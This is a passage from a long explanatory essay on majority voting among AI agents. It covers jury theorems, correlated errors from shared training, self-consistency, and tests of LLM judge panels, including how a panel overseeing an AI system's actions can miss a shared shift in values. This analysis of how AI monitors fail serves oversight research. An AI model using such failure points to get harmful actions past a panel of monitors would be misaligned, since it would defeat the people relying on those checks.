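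Suppose instead that each agent's values have shifted independently, and that these shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The shifts then act as additional noise, and the average score of 101 agents will typically be within about 1.4 points of the truth. A panel therefore protects against drifting values only if they drift separately. Whatever shifts all the agents' values together is a common cause unrelated to the correct answer, like the heat of a courtroom.

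The shared shift can be detected only by comparing the agents' scores with the true harm, as the company would score it. Comparing the agents with one another doesn't reveal it, because *b* cancels out of the difference between two agents' scores, leaving ε<sub>*i*</sub> − ε<sub>*j*</sub>. If the shift is the same on every question, the correlation between the agents' numerical errors doesn't reveal it either, because a correlation coefficient measures how errors vary around their averages. For example, two agents that both score every action 10 points too low, with independent noise, have uncorrelated numerical errors.

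### Several possible answers

With more than two answers, a plurality vote can succeed even when each voter is right less than half the time, provided each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. List and Goodin (2001) prove in *Epistemic Democracy* that if the voters are also independent and all have the same probabilities, the correct answer is the most likely winner in a group of any size and almost certain to win in a very large group.

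The proof of the first claim compares the correct answer with one wrong answer. It pairs each result in which the correct answer wins with the result in which the two answers' vote totals are exchanged, so that the wrong answer wins. If the correct answer has probability *p*, the wrong one has probability *q*, and the correct answer leads the wrong one by *d* votes, the first result is (*p*/*q*)<sup>*d*</sup> times as likely as the second. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and a lead of two votes, for example, it is about 1.8 times as likely. Since the first result is more likely in every pair, the correct answer is more likely to win than the wrong one. The second claim follows from the law of large numbers, because each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability.

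The theorem's guarantee is weaker for small groups. If each voter chooses among three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, List and Goodin calculate that the most likely choice wins outright 41 percent of the time with 11 voters, 69 percent with 101 and 97 percent with 1,001. If the correct answer is the one with probability 0.35, the most likely choice is wrong but still wins at these rates, so adding voters makes that wrong answer win more often.

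A group can therefore usually choose wrong even when each voter does better than a random guess. Goodin and Estlund give a case with four answers in which each voter chooses the correct one with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.4, and the other two with probability 0.15 each. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Because the voters' errors are concentrated on one answer, the correct answer wins about 10 percent of the time with 101 voters, and less than once in 10,000 questions with 1,001.

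An example adapted from Goodin and Estlund connects this to the case of two answers. Voters choose among twelve answers, picking the correct one with probability 0.12 and each wrong one with probability 0.08. Suppose run-offs eliminate the least popular answer each time, and its supporters spread over the remaining answers in proportion to the support those answers already have. The correct answer then wins the final vote 60 to 40, so a competence of 0.12 among twelve answers corresponds to one of 0.6 between two. In the case with four answers, the correct answer would lose a final vote against its strongest rival 43 to 57, so the voters' corresponding competence between two answers is below one half.

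Over many questions, the accuracy of a large plurality vote approaches the share of questions on which voters are more likely to choose the correct answer than any other, whether the votes come from many people or from one model sampled repeatedly. A different voting rule may not help. List and Goodin compare plurality with four rules that use full rankings. With 51 voters, each with a 0.4 probability of choosing the correct answer and 0.3 for each of two wrong ones, the correct answer wins 67 percent of the time under plurality and up to 78 percent under the other rules. But in their model a voter's lower rankings follow the same probabilities as the first choice, so a wrong answer that is the most likely first choice tends to win under all five rules. Rankings could help the correct answer win only if voters who don't rank it first tend to rank it second.

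### Reversing the votes

A voter who is wrong 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one who is right 70 percent of the time, provided someone knows to do the opposite. The best possible weighting of votes does this automatically. When independent voters differ in competence and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each voter the weight

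$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight is 0.85 at competence 0.7, zero at 0.5 and −0.85 at 0.3. A negative weight reverses the vote, which Romaniega Sancho considers problematic in real elections and would avoid by giving every voter a weight of at least one. A company could reverse an AI agent's votes without wronging anyone, since it doesn't owe its software a vote.

It is hard to know when to do so from the votes alone. Goodin and Estlund note that if a large electorate of independent, equally competent voters splits 60 to 40, their competence must be about 0.6 or about 0.4. One then has to judge which is more credible. People who generally trust their fellow citizens may find a competence of 0.3 incredible after a vote of 70 to 30, but they can hardly rule out 0.499 after a vote of 50.1 to 49.9. Dismissing 0.3 is reasonable when nothing suggests a common error. But if a misleading source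 or a shared shift in values is a serious possibility, a competence of 0.3 is credible and would produce the same 70 to 30 split.

Feedback on past decisions can show whether voters are usually wrong, but only if it covers the right class of questions. In the deletion example, an agent answers 62 percent of all questions correctly, which gives no reason to reverse its votes. Reversing every vote would lower a large panel's accuracy from 80 to 20 percent, while reversing only the votes on hard questions would raise it to nearly 100 percent. So the argument that voters who are usually wrong would notice and correct themselves applies to a bad overall record, but not to a bad record on a minority of questions that nobody has examined separately.

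We must also be able to recognise the class before we know the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions trials in which witnesses seem honest but are lying, a class of cases that jurors probably tend to get wrong. A court could not use this to reverse verdicts, since it would first have to discover who was lying. Folders that contain customer records are a more useful class because anyone can check whether a folder contains them.

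An imperfect way of recognising hard questions can do more harm than good. Suppose the company reverses a large panel's decision whenever a question has some warning sign. If the sign appears on 60 percent of hard questions and 10 percent of easy ones, accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent. If it appears on 20 percent of easy questions instead, accuracy falls to 76 percent, because most of the reversed decisions were right. Reversal helps only if the panel is wrong on more than half of the questions that have the sign. When the panel is large, feedback on a few of these questions can be enough to establish this. A panel that was right half the time on them would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting five in a row wrong.

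Correcting for a voter who is known to be usually wrong is hard when there are more than two possible answers. Goodin and Estlund describe a large vote that splits 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent among four answers. If the winner is wrong, any of the other three could be correct. The runner-up might be the best guess, but the winner being wrong does not show that it is.

Reversing the votes is also the wrong correction for a shared shift in values. The panel that scores harm 10 points too low is wrong only about actions with a true harm between 50 and 60, so reversing all its votes would make many correct decisions wrong. Lowering its limit from 50 to 40 would cancel the shift exactly. To detect the shift from votes alone, the company would need to score some actions near the limit itself and then test the panel on them. A test using only plainly harmless and plainly harmful actions could easily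 miss the shift, because the panel would make almost no mistakes on them.

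## Shared training as a common cause of AI agents' votes

Several agents on a panel can have the same shift in values, or be wrong about the same class of questions, because the same data, developers or documents shaped them. Causal graphs like those of Dietrich and Spiekermann show which agents share which influences.

### The causal graph of an AI vote

A language model's vote has four direct causes: the model's weights, the prompt, any documents the agent has retrieved, and the random numbers that help select each word. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. They depend on the model's architecture, the pre-training text, and preference data, which record which of two replies people or other models rated higher. They also depend on older models, because developers train new models partly on older models' outputs.

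*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a comparison of AI and human legal judgments, notes that leading models may have been trained on much of the same web text, especially from the public archive Common Crawl. It adds that developers use similar architectures, training objectives and fine-tuning methods.

How much of the graph the members of a panel share depends on the kind of panel, assuming that they vote without reading one another's answers:

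| Panel | What the members share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One model asked repeatedly | Training data, weights, prompt, documents | Random numbers |
| One model with different prompts | Training data, weights, perhaps documents | Prompts, random numbers |
| Different models from one developer | Much of the training data, often the architecture, usually the prompt and documents | Weights, random numbers |
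| Models from different developers | Overlapping web text, perhaps outputs of the same older models, usually the prompt and documents | Weights, the rest of the training data, random numbers |

With the weights, prompts and documents fixed, the agents' votes depend only on random numbers, which are drawn separately for each vote. The votes on any single question are therefore independent, even if all the agents are copies of one model. Correlation appears across many questions because the agents' competence rises and falls together from one question to the next. Shared training can contribute to this correlation by making different models' competence low on the same questions.

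For many factual questions, a model can learn the answer only from what people have written. This resembles Dietrich and List's trial, in which all jurors see the same evidence. If most web pages repeat a misconception, models that learn from those pages will tend to repeat it. Models are less prone to this on questions they can work out for themselves, such as arithmetic problems.

### Copies of one model

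Self-consistency takes a majority vote among answers sampled from one model. With enough samples, it returns the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM 540B correctly answered 56.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with one chain of reasoning per problem, and 74.4 percent with a vote among 40. The guide also states that accuracy always improves with more samples, but that is true only if the correct answer is usually the model's most likely one.

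*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy can rise and then fall as a system collects more votes, and attributed this to the mix of easy and hard questions within a task. The accuracy of the group described earlier, with competence 0.8 on half of all problems and 0.4 on the rest, likewise rises from 60 percent with one voter to 63 percent with five, then falls towards 50 percent as more are added.

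Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on a question. A small Qwen model and a small Llama model answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and the Llama model's from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, but it lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama.

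A vote among 64 samples nearly always returns the model's most likely answer, so that answer must be wrong on about 63 percent of the questions for Qwen. On such a question, a single sample is sometimes correct by chance, but a vote almost never is. The resulting loss in accuracy is usually small because single samples are seldom correct on these questions. Gains are rarer than losses but can be large, up to 66 points for Qwen, when the correct answer is the most likely one but appears in only a minority of samples. A stronger model's most likely answer would be wrong on fewer questions, but taking more samples would not help with those questions.

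Researchers can test whether samples are independent once the question and the model are fixed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined cases in which the winning answer was wrong. They used some runs to estimate how likely a model was to give each answer, simulated independent draws with those probabilities, and compared the simulated agreement with that in a run they had set aside. For five models with downloadable weights, independent draws reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81 to 93 percent of it on multiple-choice science questions, but only 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics.

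The GPT-4.1 samples within a run therefore seem to share something besides the weights and the question. Letting the model's preferences vary from run to run more than accounts for the difference. One possible reason for such variation is that settings changed between runs, but the public data that Zhang and colleagues used do not record the settings. The comparison with the other five models is also imperfect, because they all went through the same controlled procedure and GPT-4.1 did not.

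The software that runs a model can also add common causes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models answer a set of questions many times. When every answer had its own random seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers, Ali detected no tendency for answers to different questions to be right or wrong together. The tendency appeared when all questions in one pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. This need not make votes on a single question dependent, but it means that one unlucky pass can produce several wrong decisions.

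Li and Hai found that a majority vote among three samples from the same model was hardly better than a single sample. In their study, 28 models judged 1,557 items, such as factual claims and computer programs, four times each. The latent correlation between samples of the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Latent correlations describe the continuous scores assumed to lie behind yes-or-no votes, and they are higher than the correlations between correctness events.

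Such a high correlation is compatible with the samples being independent on each question. De Finetti's theorem explains why, since the correlation depends on how much competence varies from question to question. If a model almost always gives the same answer when asked the same question, its competence is close to 1 on some questions and close to 0 on the others, which brings the correlation close to 1. A vote among the samples then has almost no randomness to average out.

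### Different models with the same wrong answers

Panels of different models would avoid this problem if the models were wrong about different questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared developer, shared architecture and high accuracy each add to this agreement.

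| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by sharing a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by sharing an architecture | 7.6 points | not estimated |
| Added when both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

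Models from different developers also make correlated errors, since sharing a developer accounts for only a small part of the agreement. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. A company that picks models from different brands for its panel could therefore end up with near-copies.

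Agreement on wrong answers differs from correlation in whether models answer correctly. Two models might miss largely separate sets of questions and still choose the same wrong option whenever both miss one. Such agreement matters most in plurality votes, where a wrong answer wins if it gets more votes than the correct one. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the measure is uninformative.

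Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also counts agreement on correct answers, and subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models are each right 60 percent of the time on questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 36 percent of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5 percent. If they agree on 60 percent of questions, κ is about 0.32. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, not just their chosen answers.

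Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On two sets of hard questions, κ was higher in the more accurate groups. The trend also appears when κ is calculated from the models' chosen answers alone, without their probabilities, so greater confidence among the better models would not fully explain it.

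In both studies, errors became more alike as models improved. The studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they do not show whether the trend has continued among the much stronger models of 2026.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the average correlation between two models' errors, which is the quantity that Ladha's bound requires. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which is the highest value in the earlier tables of effective votes and far above 0.08, the limit from Ladha's bound at competence 0.7. On two related tasks it was 0.35 and 0.33. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

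Li and Hai found similar results for models from different families, with a latent correlation of about 0.6. For two voters who are each right 80% of the time, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between whether one is right and whether the other is. After adjusting for capability and task, they found that belonging to the same family had no clear effect on how often models approved the same bad items. Using models from several suppliers may therefore add less independence than one would expect.

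Correlations between AI models' forecast errors can overstate how similar the models' forecasts are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error includes the same outcome, which by itself creates correlation. Two forecasters who always answer "50 percent" have perfectly correlated errors, even if they share no sources. Correlations calculated separately for events that happened and events that did not would be more informative.

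### Open-ended answers and shared values

Models also reply similarly to requests that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. They measured the similarity of replies with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some replies shared whole phrases. They suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs may explain this, but say the causes remain unclear.

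Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two replies to the same request will look similar whatever ideas they express. They found that 20 to 32 percent of reply pairs with different ideas exceed a similarity of 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues emphasise. The pairs in the original study exceed it two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only part of their similarity.

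Schaeffer and colleagues also found that when 15 models from three companies wrote metaphors about time, 80 percent of the replies compared it to a river. They note that the hivemind study has no human baseline. But Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett (2025) that compares models with people and finds the models' replies to creative tasks much more alike than people's.

The similarity may begin early in training, before fine-tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) varied the fine-tuning examples in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* and found that the examples could reveal and amplify convergence on similar replies but not introduce it. Prompts alone could produce similar convergence in base models, which have had no fine-tuning. This fits with Goel and colleagues' finding that similarity rises with capability in base models, but more steeply in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

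Evidence that models share values, not just phrases, is less direct. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that fine-tuned models lean left in their political opinions. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments of each of many replies or pairs of replies. Models' ratings of the same replies matched people's less well where the human judges disagreed. Jiang and colleagues think developers tend to assume a single standard of quality where people have several.

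Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, a task that depends partly on judgement. The models' differences from human scores had an average correlation of about 0.65. In a simulated market, each of 20 firms used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the result does not measure shared prejudice alone.

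Cultural leanings can also affect models' answers to questions of fact. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them. For independent models to all be wrong that often on equally hard questions, each would have to be right only 51 percent of the time. The paper's title describes the models as converging on an "imperial cartography of writing".

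None of this shows that models from different developers would wrongly approve the same harmful actions. A shared political leaning doesn't necessarily change when they consider an action too dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to compare the models' scores for particular actions with a written safety standard, especially for actions close to the limit of what the standard allows.

### Rival explanations

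Models' errors can be correlated because some questions are hard for everyone, so correlation alone does not show that shared training caused the errors. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between four models' correctness on the same items, and uses them to support measuring an item's difficulty by how many models miss it. Kohli instead takes a similar figure as a sign that models lack independence.

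Kohli tested whether item difficulty explains the correlation between models' errors by grouping items according to how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors within these groups, which preserves the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans, at least as measured by these broad groups, explains only a small part of the correlation.

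Ali's results seem to point the other way. Ali asked 24 AI models the same 500 questions and fitted a statistical model in which each AI model has one level of skill and each question one level of difficulty. After Ali corrected for a preference for certain answer letters, the statistical model explained nearly all of the pattern of right and wrong answers. One small Llama model, for example, answered "A" 81 percent of the time, which made it look knowledgeable whenever "A" was correct. The small part left unexplained depended mainly on two pairs of near-duplicate models.

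The two results are compatible because the studies measure difficulty differently. Ali estimates it from the AI models' answers, so a question counts as difficult if all the models lack the same fact, even if a gap in their shared training text is the reason. Kohli's measure comes from people, who did not learn from that text in the same way. When people find a question easy but most models get it wrong, shared training is a plausible cause of the errors.

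The accuracy of a majority vote among many agents depends only on the share of hard questions, so predicting it doesn't require knowing why those questions are hard. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy. Differently trained models could help if shared training is the cause, but they would help much less if the questions would mislead any reader.

Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause, and they could even create the trend with capability. Suppose 5 percent of the official answers to four-option questions are wrong, and two models make their real errors independently and at random. If each model is actually correct 60 percent of the time, they choose the same option on 37 percent of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is actually correct 95 percent of the time, this rises to 91 percent, because on most of those questions both models chose the correct answer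 and the key is wrong.

The answer key is worth checking wherever many models agree on a different answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On many of them, far more models chose the same wrong option than chance would predict. The models may share a misconception or the key may be wrong, and the only way to tell is to work out the answers.

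Where researchers have checked, errors in the answer key explain little of the models' agreement on wrong answers. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues. Its annotators reviewed 532 "wrong" answers that had each occurred at least six times, and found only three that the key should have accepted. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, also found that models which miss an item tend to choose the same wrong option. Removing items of doubtful quality changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but that figure does not show how much the removal changed agreement on wrong options.

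Similar architecture is harder to rule out. Almost all the models in these studies are transformers, the standard design for language models. Goel and colleagues compared them with a Falcon model that uses a different design, Mamba, and concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, but their figures are less clear. Among fine-tuned models, the Falcon transformer's similarity to a Llama model was 0.17, while the Falcon Mamba model's was 0.07. This gap could come from architecture or from differences in the two Falcon models' training.

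*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute attention over the words of a text, and its results suggest a smaller role for architecture. Models of the same family and data but different sizes had an average agreement of 0.89. Models from different laboratories averaged 0.79 if they shared an architecture, and 0.76 if they differed in architecture, data and how they split text into pieces. This difference of 0.03 is smaller than the variation within each group. Models with similar attention may still make different errors.

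### An experiment that could separate the causes

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models themselves. They could prepare two bodies of text with no documents in common and train several small models on each, using two architectures and different random starting points. The models and a group of people would then answer the same questions, graded against a carefully checked answer key. If shared text causes shared errors, models trained on the same text should make more of the same mistakes than models that share only an architecture. If the questions themselves cause the shared errors, the correlation between models' errors should be about equal for all pairs, and people should tend to miss the same questions.

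Bommasani and Creel (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained some prediction systems on the same data and others on separate data. Sharing training data reliably made the systems' outcomes more alike, so the same people were more likely to get bad results from all of them. Bommasani and Creel used standard tests of algorithmic fairness rather than votes by language models, but they controlled whether the systems shared data instead of inferring its effect from a correlation.

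Two bodies of text with no documents in common can still contain the same popular misconceptions, because people everywhere repeat them. The researchers could therefore invent some false claims and add them to only one body of text. If only the models trained on that text repeated the claims, whatever their architecture, the text would be the cause. By varying how often each claim appears, they could also measure how much repetition it takes to lower the models' competence on a question below one half.

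## How accurate majorities of AI agents have proved in tests

Correlated errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy, but researchers have to test a panel to learn how often its majority is right. They compare the majority's accuracy with that of the panel's average member, that of its best member, or the accuracy the majority would have if members erred independently. A majority can beat the average member and lose to the best one on the same questions, so studies with similar data can reach opposite conclusions about whether voting helps.

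### Panels of judges

Developers often have language models grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In 2024 Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large grader with a panel of smaller, diverse models. According to Kohli, these panels did better than single large graders on six datasets.

Kohli's own panel, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, had nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as implication, contradiction or neither, and the most common label among the 100 human annotators counted as correct. The nine votes amounted to 2.18 effective votes. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, the best judge on 71.8 percent and the average judge on 67.5 percent. The majority got two more pairs right than the best judge, a smaller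 number than the eleven pairs on which the vote was tied and an arbitrary rule chose the label.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. Because some pairs are hard for every judge, Kohli split the pairs into three equal groups by how much the annotators disagreed. Within each group, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label, separately for each correct label, and used these rates to simulate nine votes on every pair. For example, if a judge had answered "neither" on 60 percent of the most disputed pairs for which "neither" was correct, its simulated vote on such a pair had a 60 percent chance of being right, regardless of the other votes. Over 10,000 repetitions per pair, the simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time, 22 percentage points above the real majority's accuracy.

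Allowing for difficulty barely changes this figure. A vote among nine independent judges, each 67.5 percent accurate and with errors split equally between the two wrong labels, would also be right about 94 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains 6.8 percent of the gap with three groups and 13.5 percent with ten. But the simulation classes a pair as easy if people find it easy, even when most models find it hard, and then counts the models' shared failure as lost independence. A better voting rule therefore could not get 94 percent from these nine models, because reaching that score would require a panel whose members find different questions hard.

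The panel did no better on three further tests: applying the same three labels to other sentences (SNLI), choosing which of two explanations fits a pair of observations (AlphaNLI), and choosing the better of two replies (RewardBench).

| Test | Majority | Best judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
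| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in reverse order or making the models' answers more random changed the majority's accuracy on MNLI by less than one percentage point. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that accuracy to 69.2 percent and raised the average correlation to 0.46. Dropping a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

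A weakness of the study is that its answer key is the annotators' own most common label. Kohli acknowledges that where annotators split almost evenly, this label may be a preference and not a correct answer. Kohli also estimates that ten annotators are worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, more than twice as many as the nine models. But the annotators' most common label can never count as wrong under this key, so they probably look more independent than they would if someone else had written it.

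### Why better weighting recovered so little

Giving better judges more weight might close part of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on items with known answers. Of these two methods, Dawid–Skene had the best result, on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent and closed about 11 percent of the gap. On MNLI it lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent, while weighting by accuracy raised it only to 72.2 percent. A third rule, which set weights from the correlations between judges, closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI, and Kohli considers it too unstable to count.

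Where all nine judges chose the same wrong label, no set of positive weights can correct the error. Weighting changes the result only when judges disagree and the weights differ enough. The judges' accuracies on MNLI range from 64 to 72 percent, so if each vote counts in proportion to the judge's accuracy, any five judges still outweigh the other four. With only two possible answers, one always gets at least five of the nine votes. This would explain why weighting by accuracy did not change the scores on AlphaNLI and RewardBench.

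On SNLI, relying on the best judge alone would raise accuracy from 77.7 to 84.2 percent and close nearly half of the gap. Giving one judge all the weight is a weighting scheme, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can make up for the missing independent votes. Identifying the best judge requires known answers, but so does weighting votes by accuracy.

The known answers must also come from the same kind of question the judge will be used on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3 percent of the time, less often than the panel.

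### A large panel with unequal members

The best member's advantage is greater when a panel's members differ more in ability. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Students and lawyers wrote the questions, and experts reviewed them. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7 percent for Cohere's Command R to 90.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged about 75 percent.

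The majority answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, about 19 fewer than Gemini got right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models fail together. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Correlation must be part of the explanation, since 15 independent models with these accuracies would produce a correct majority more than 98 percent of the time. But the vote did improve on the average model, by almost ten percentage points, and it beat eleven of the fifteen models. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 beat the vote, the last three by four to eight questions.

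At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised way of combining their votes can recover them. The figure is weak evidence that the models know the answers, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of questions. The failure of simple majority voting also does not show that every other rule must fail.

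A few questions were unfair to the models because they depended on documents the models did not receive or on rulings issued after their training, and one had an inconsistent answer option. The results also cover only the format in which the models did best. On 737 questions that required written answers, no model averaged above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. There is also no simple way to take a majority of written legal arguments.

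### Three advisers who nearly always say "buy"

Future share prices cannot have been in a model's training data, unlike public test questions, which may have appeared there. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to buy or sell 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. Advice counted as correct if the price moved in the predicted direction over about a month of trading. In 177 cases, all three models advised on the same stock on the same day and the outcome was known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time and the average model 60.1 percent, while a majority of three equally accurate, independent models would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

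Zhang derives a formula for the accuracy of three voters with average competence *p* and correlation *r*, assuming that their shared competence varies from case to case according to a beta distribution:

$$M(r) = \frac{p\,\big[p+r(1-p)\big]\,\big[3-2p+r(2p-1)\big]}{1+r}$$

When *p* is above one half, the accuracy of a panel of three falls steadily as *r* rises. If *p* is 0.6, accuracy is 64.8 percent when *r* is zero, 61.3 percent when *r* is 0.39 and 60.0 percent when *r* is 0.96. A correlation like that of Kohli's judges therefore removes most of the small gain from using three voters instead of one.

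The trading correlation is extreme because the models almost always gave the same advice. When all three gave a recommendation, all three recommendations were "buy" about 96 percent of the time. Models that give the same advice are right or wrong together, however well each has reasoned. Their accuracy also depends heavily on the market. Zhang proves that as a shared lean towards buying grows stronger, the accuracy of a unanimous "buy" approaches the share of stocks that rise. In calm periods, 53 percent of stocks rose and unanimous "buy" advice was right 62 percent of the time. After market falls, 62 percent of stocks rose and the advice was right 69 percent of the time.

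The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how alike the models are. Zhang leaves out advice to hold a stock, so the comparison excludes days with two "buy" recommendations and one "hold". All three models made calls on the same stock and day only 189 times, although Claude alone made 1,109 calls. "Sell" made up 27.5 percent of all DeepSeek's calls and 1.8 percent of Claude's. The sample also provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because advice given on consecutive days is scored over almost the same month of prices, and the period included only one major sell-off.

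### Panels that match or beat trained reward models

Voting has done much better on mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model, Qwen3-235B, write twelve solutions to each problem and compared ways of picking a correct one. One method, self-consistency, takes a vote among the twelve. Another uses a reward model, a network trained to score solutions, and Liu tested four of these. Liu's "jury" consists of four models from different developers, including Qwen, and each solves the problem once without seeing the twelve solutions. The jury picks the solution whose final answer has the most support among the four models.

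| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Best of four reward models | Jury | At least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

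On all four tests the jury was at least as accurate as the best reward model, although it needed no training on graded solutions. Its lead over the strongest reward model on MATH-500 and GPQA could be due to chance, so it is fairer to say that the jury matched that model. Its lead over the weaker reward models is clearer. Liu's most striking gain over self-consistency, 20 points on AIME 2024, amounts to six problems. The gain from 65.4 to 72.6 percent on 674 olympiad problems is better evidence.

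The jury did better even though its members were not unusually independent. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, higher than the 0.39 among Kohli's judges. Repeated samples of one model had a correlation of 0.68. Liu's explanation is that the wrong answers were scattered. In mathematics, models that make different mistakes usually end up with different numbers, so a correct answer can win with only two votes.

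For the same competence and correlation, a vote can be more accurate when the voters' errors differ than when they match. Suppose four voters have competence 0.6 and a correlation of 0.47, their shared competence follows a beta distribution as in Zhang's formula, and ties are broken at random. If all their errors on a question fall on the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question, the vote is right 61 percent of the time. If no two errors ever match, it is right 72 percent of the time.

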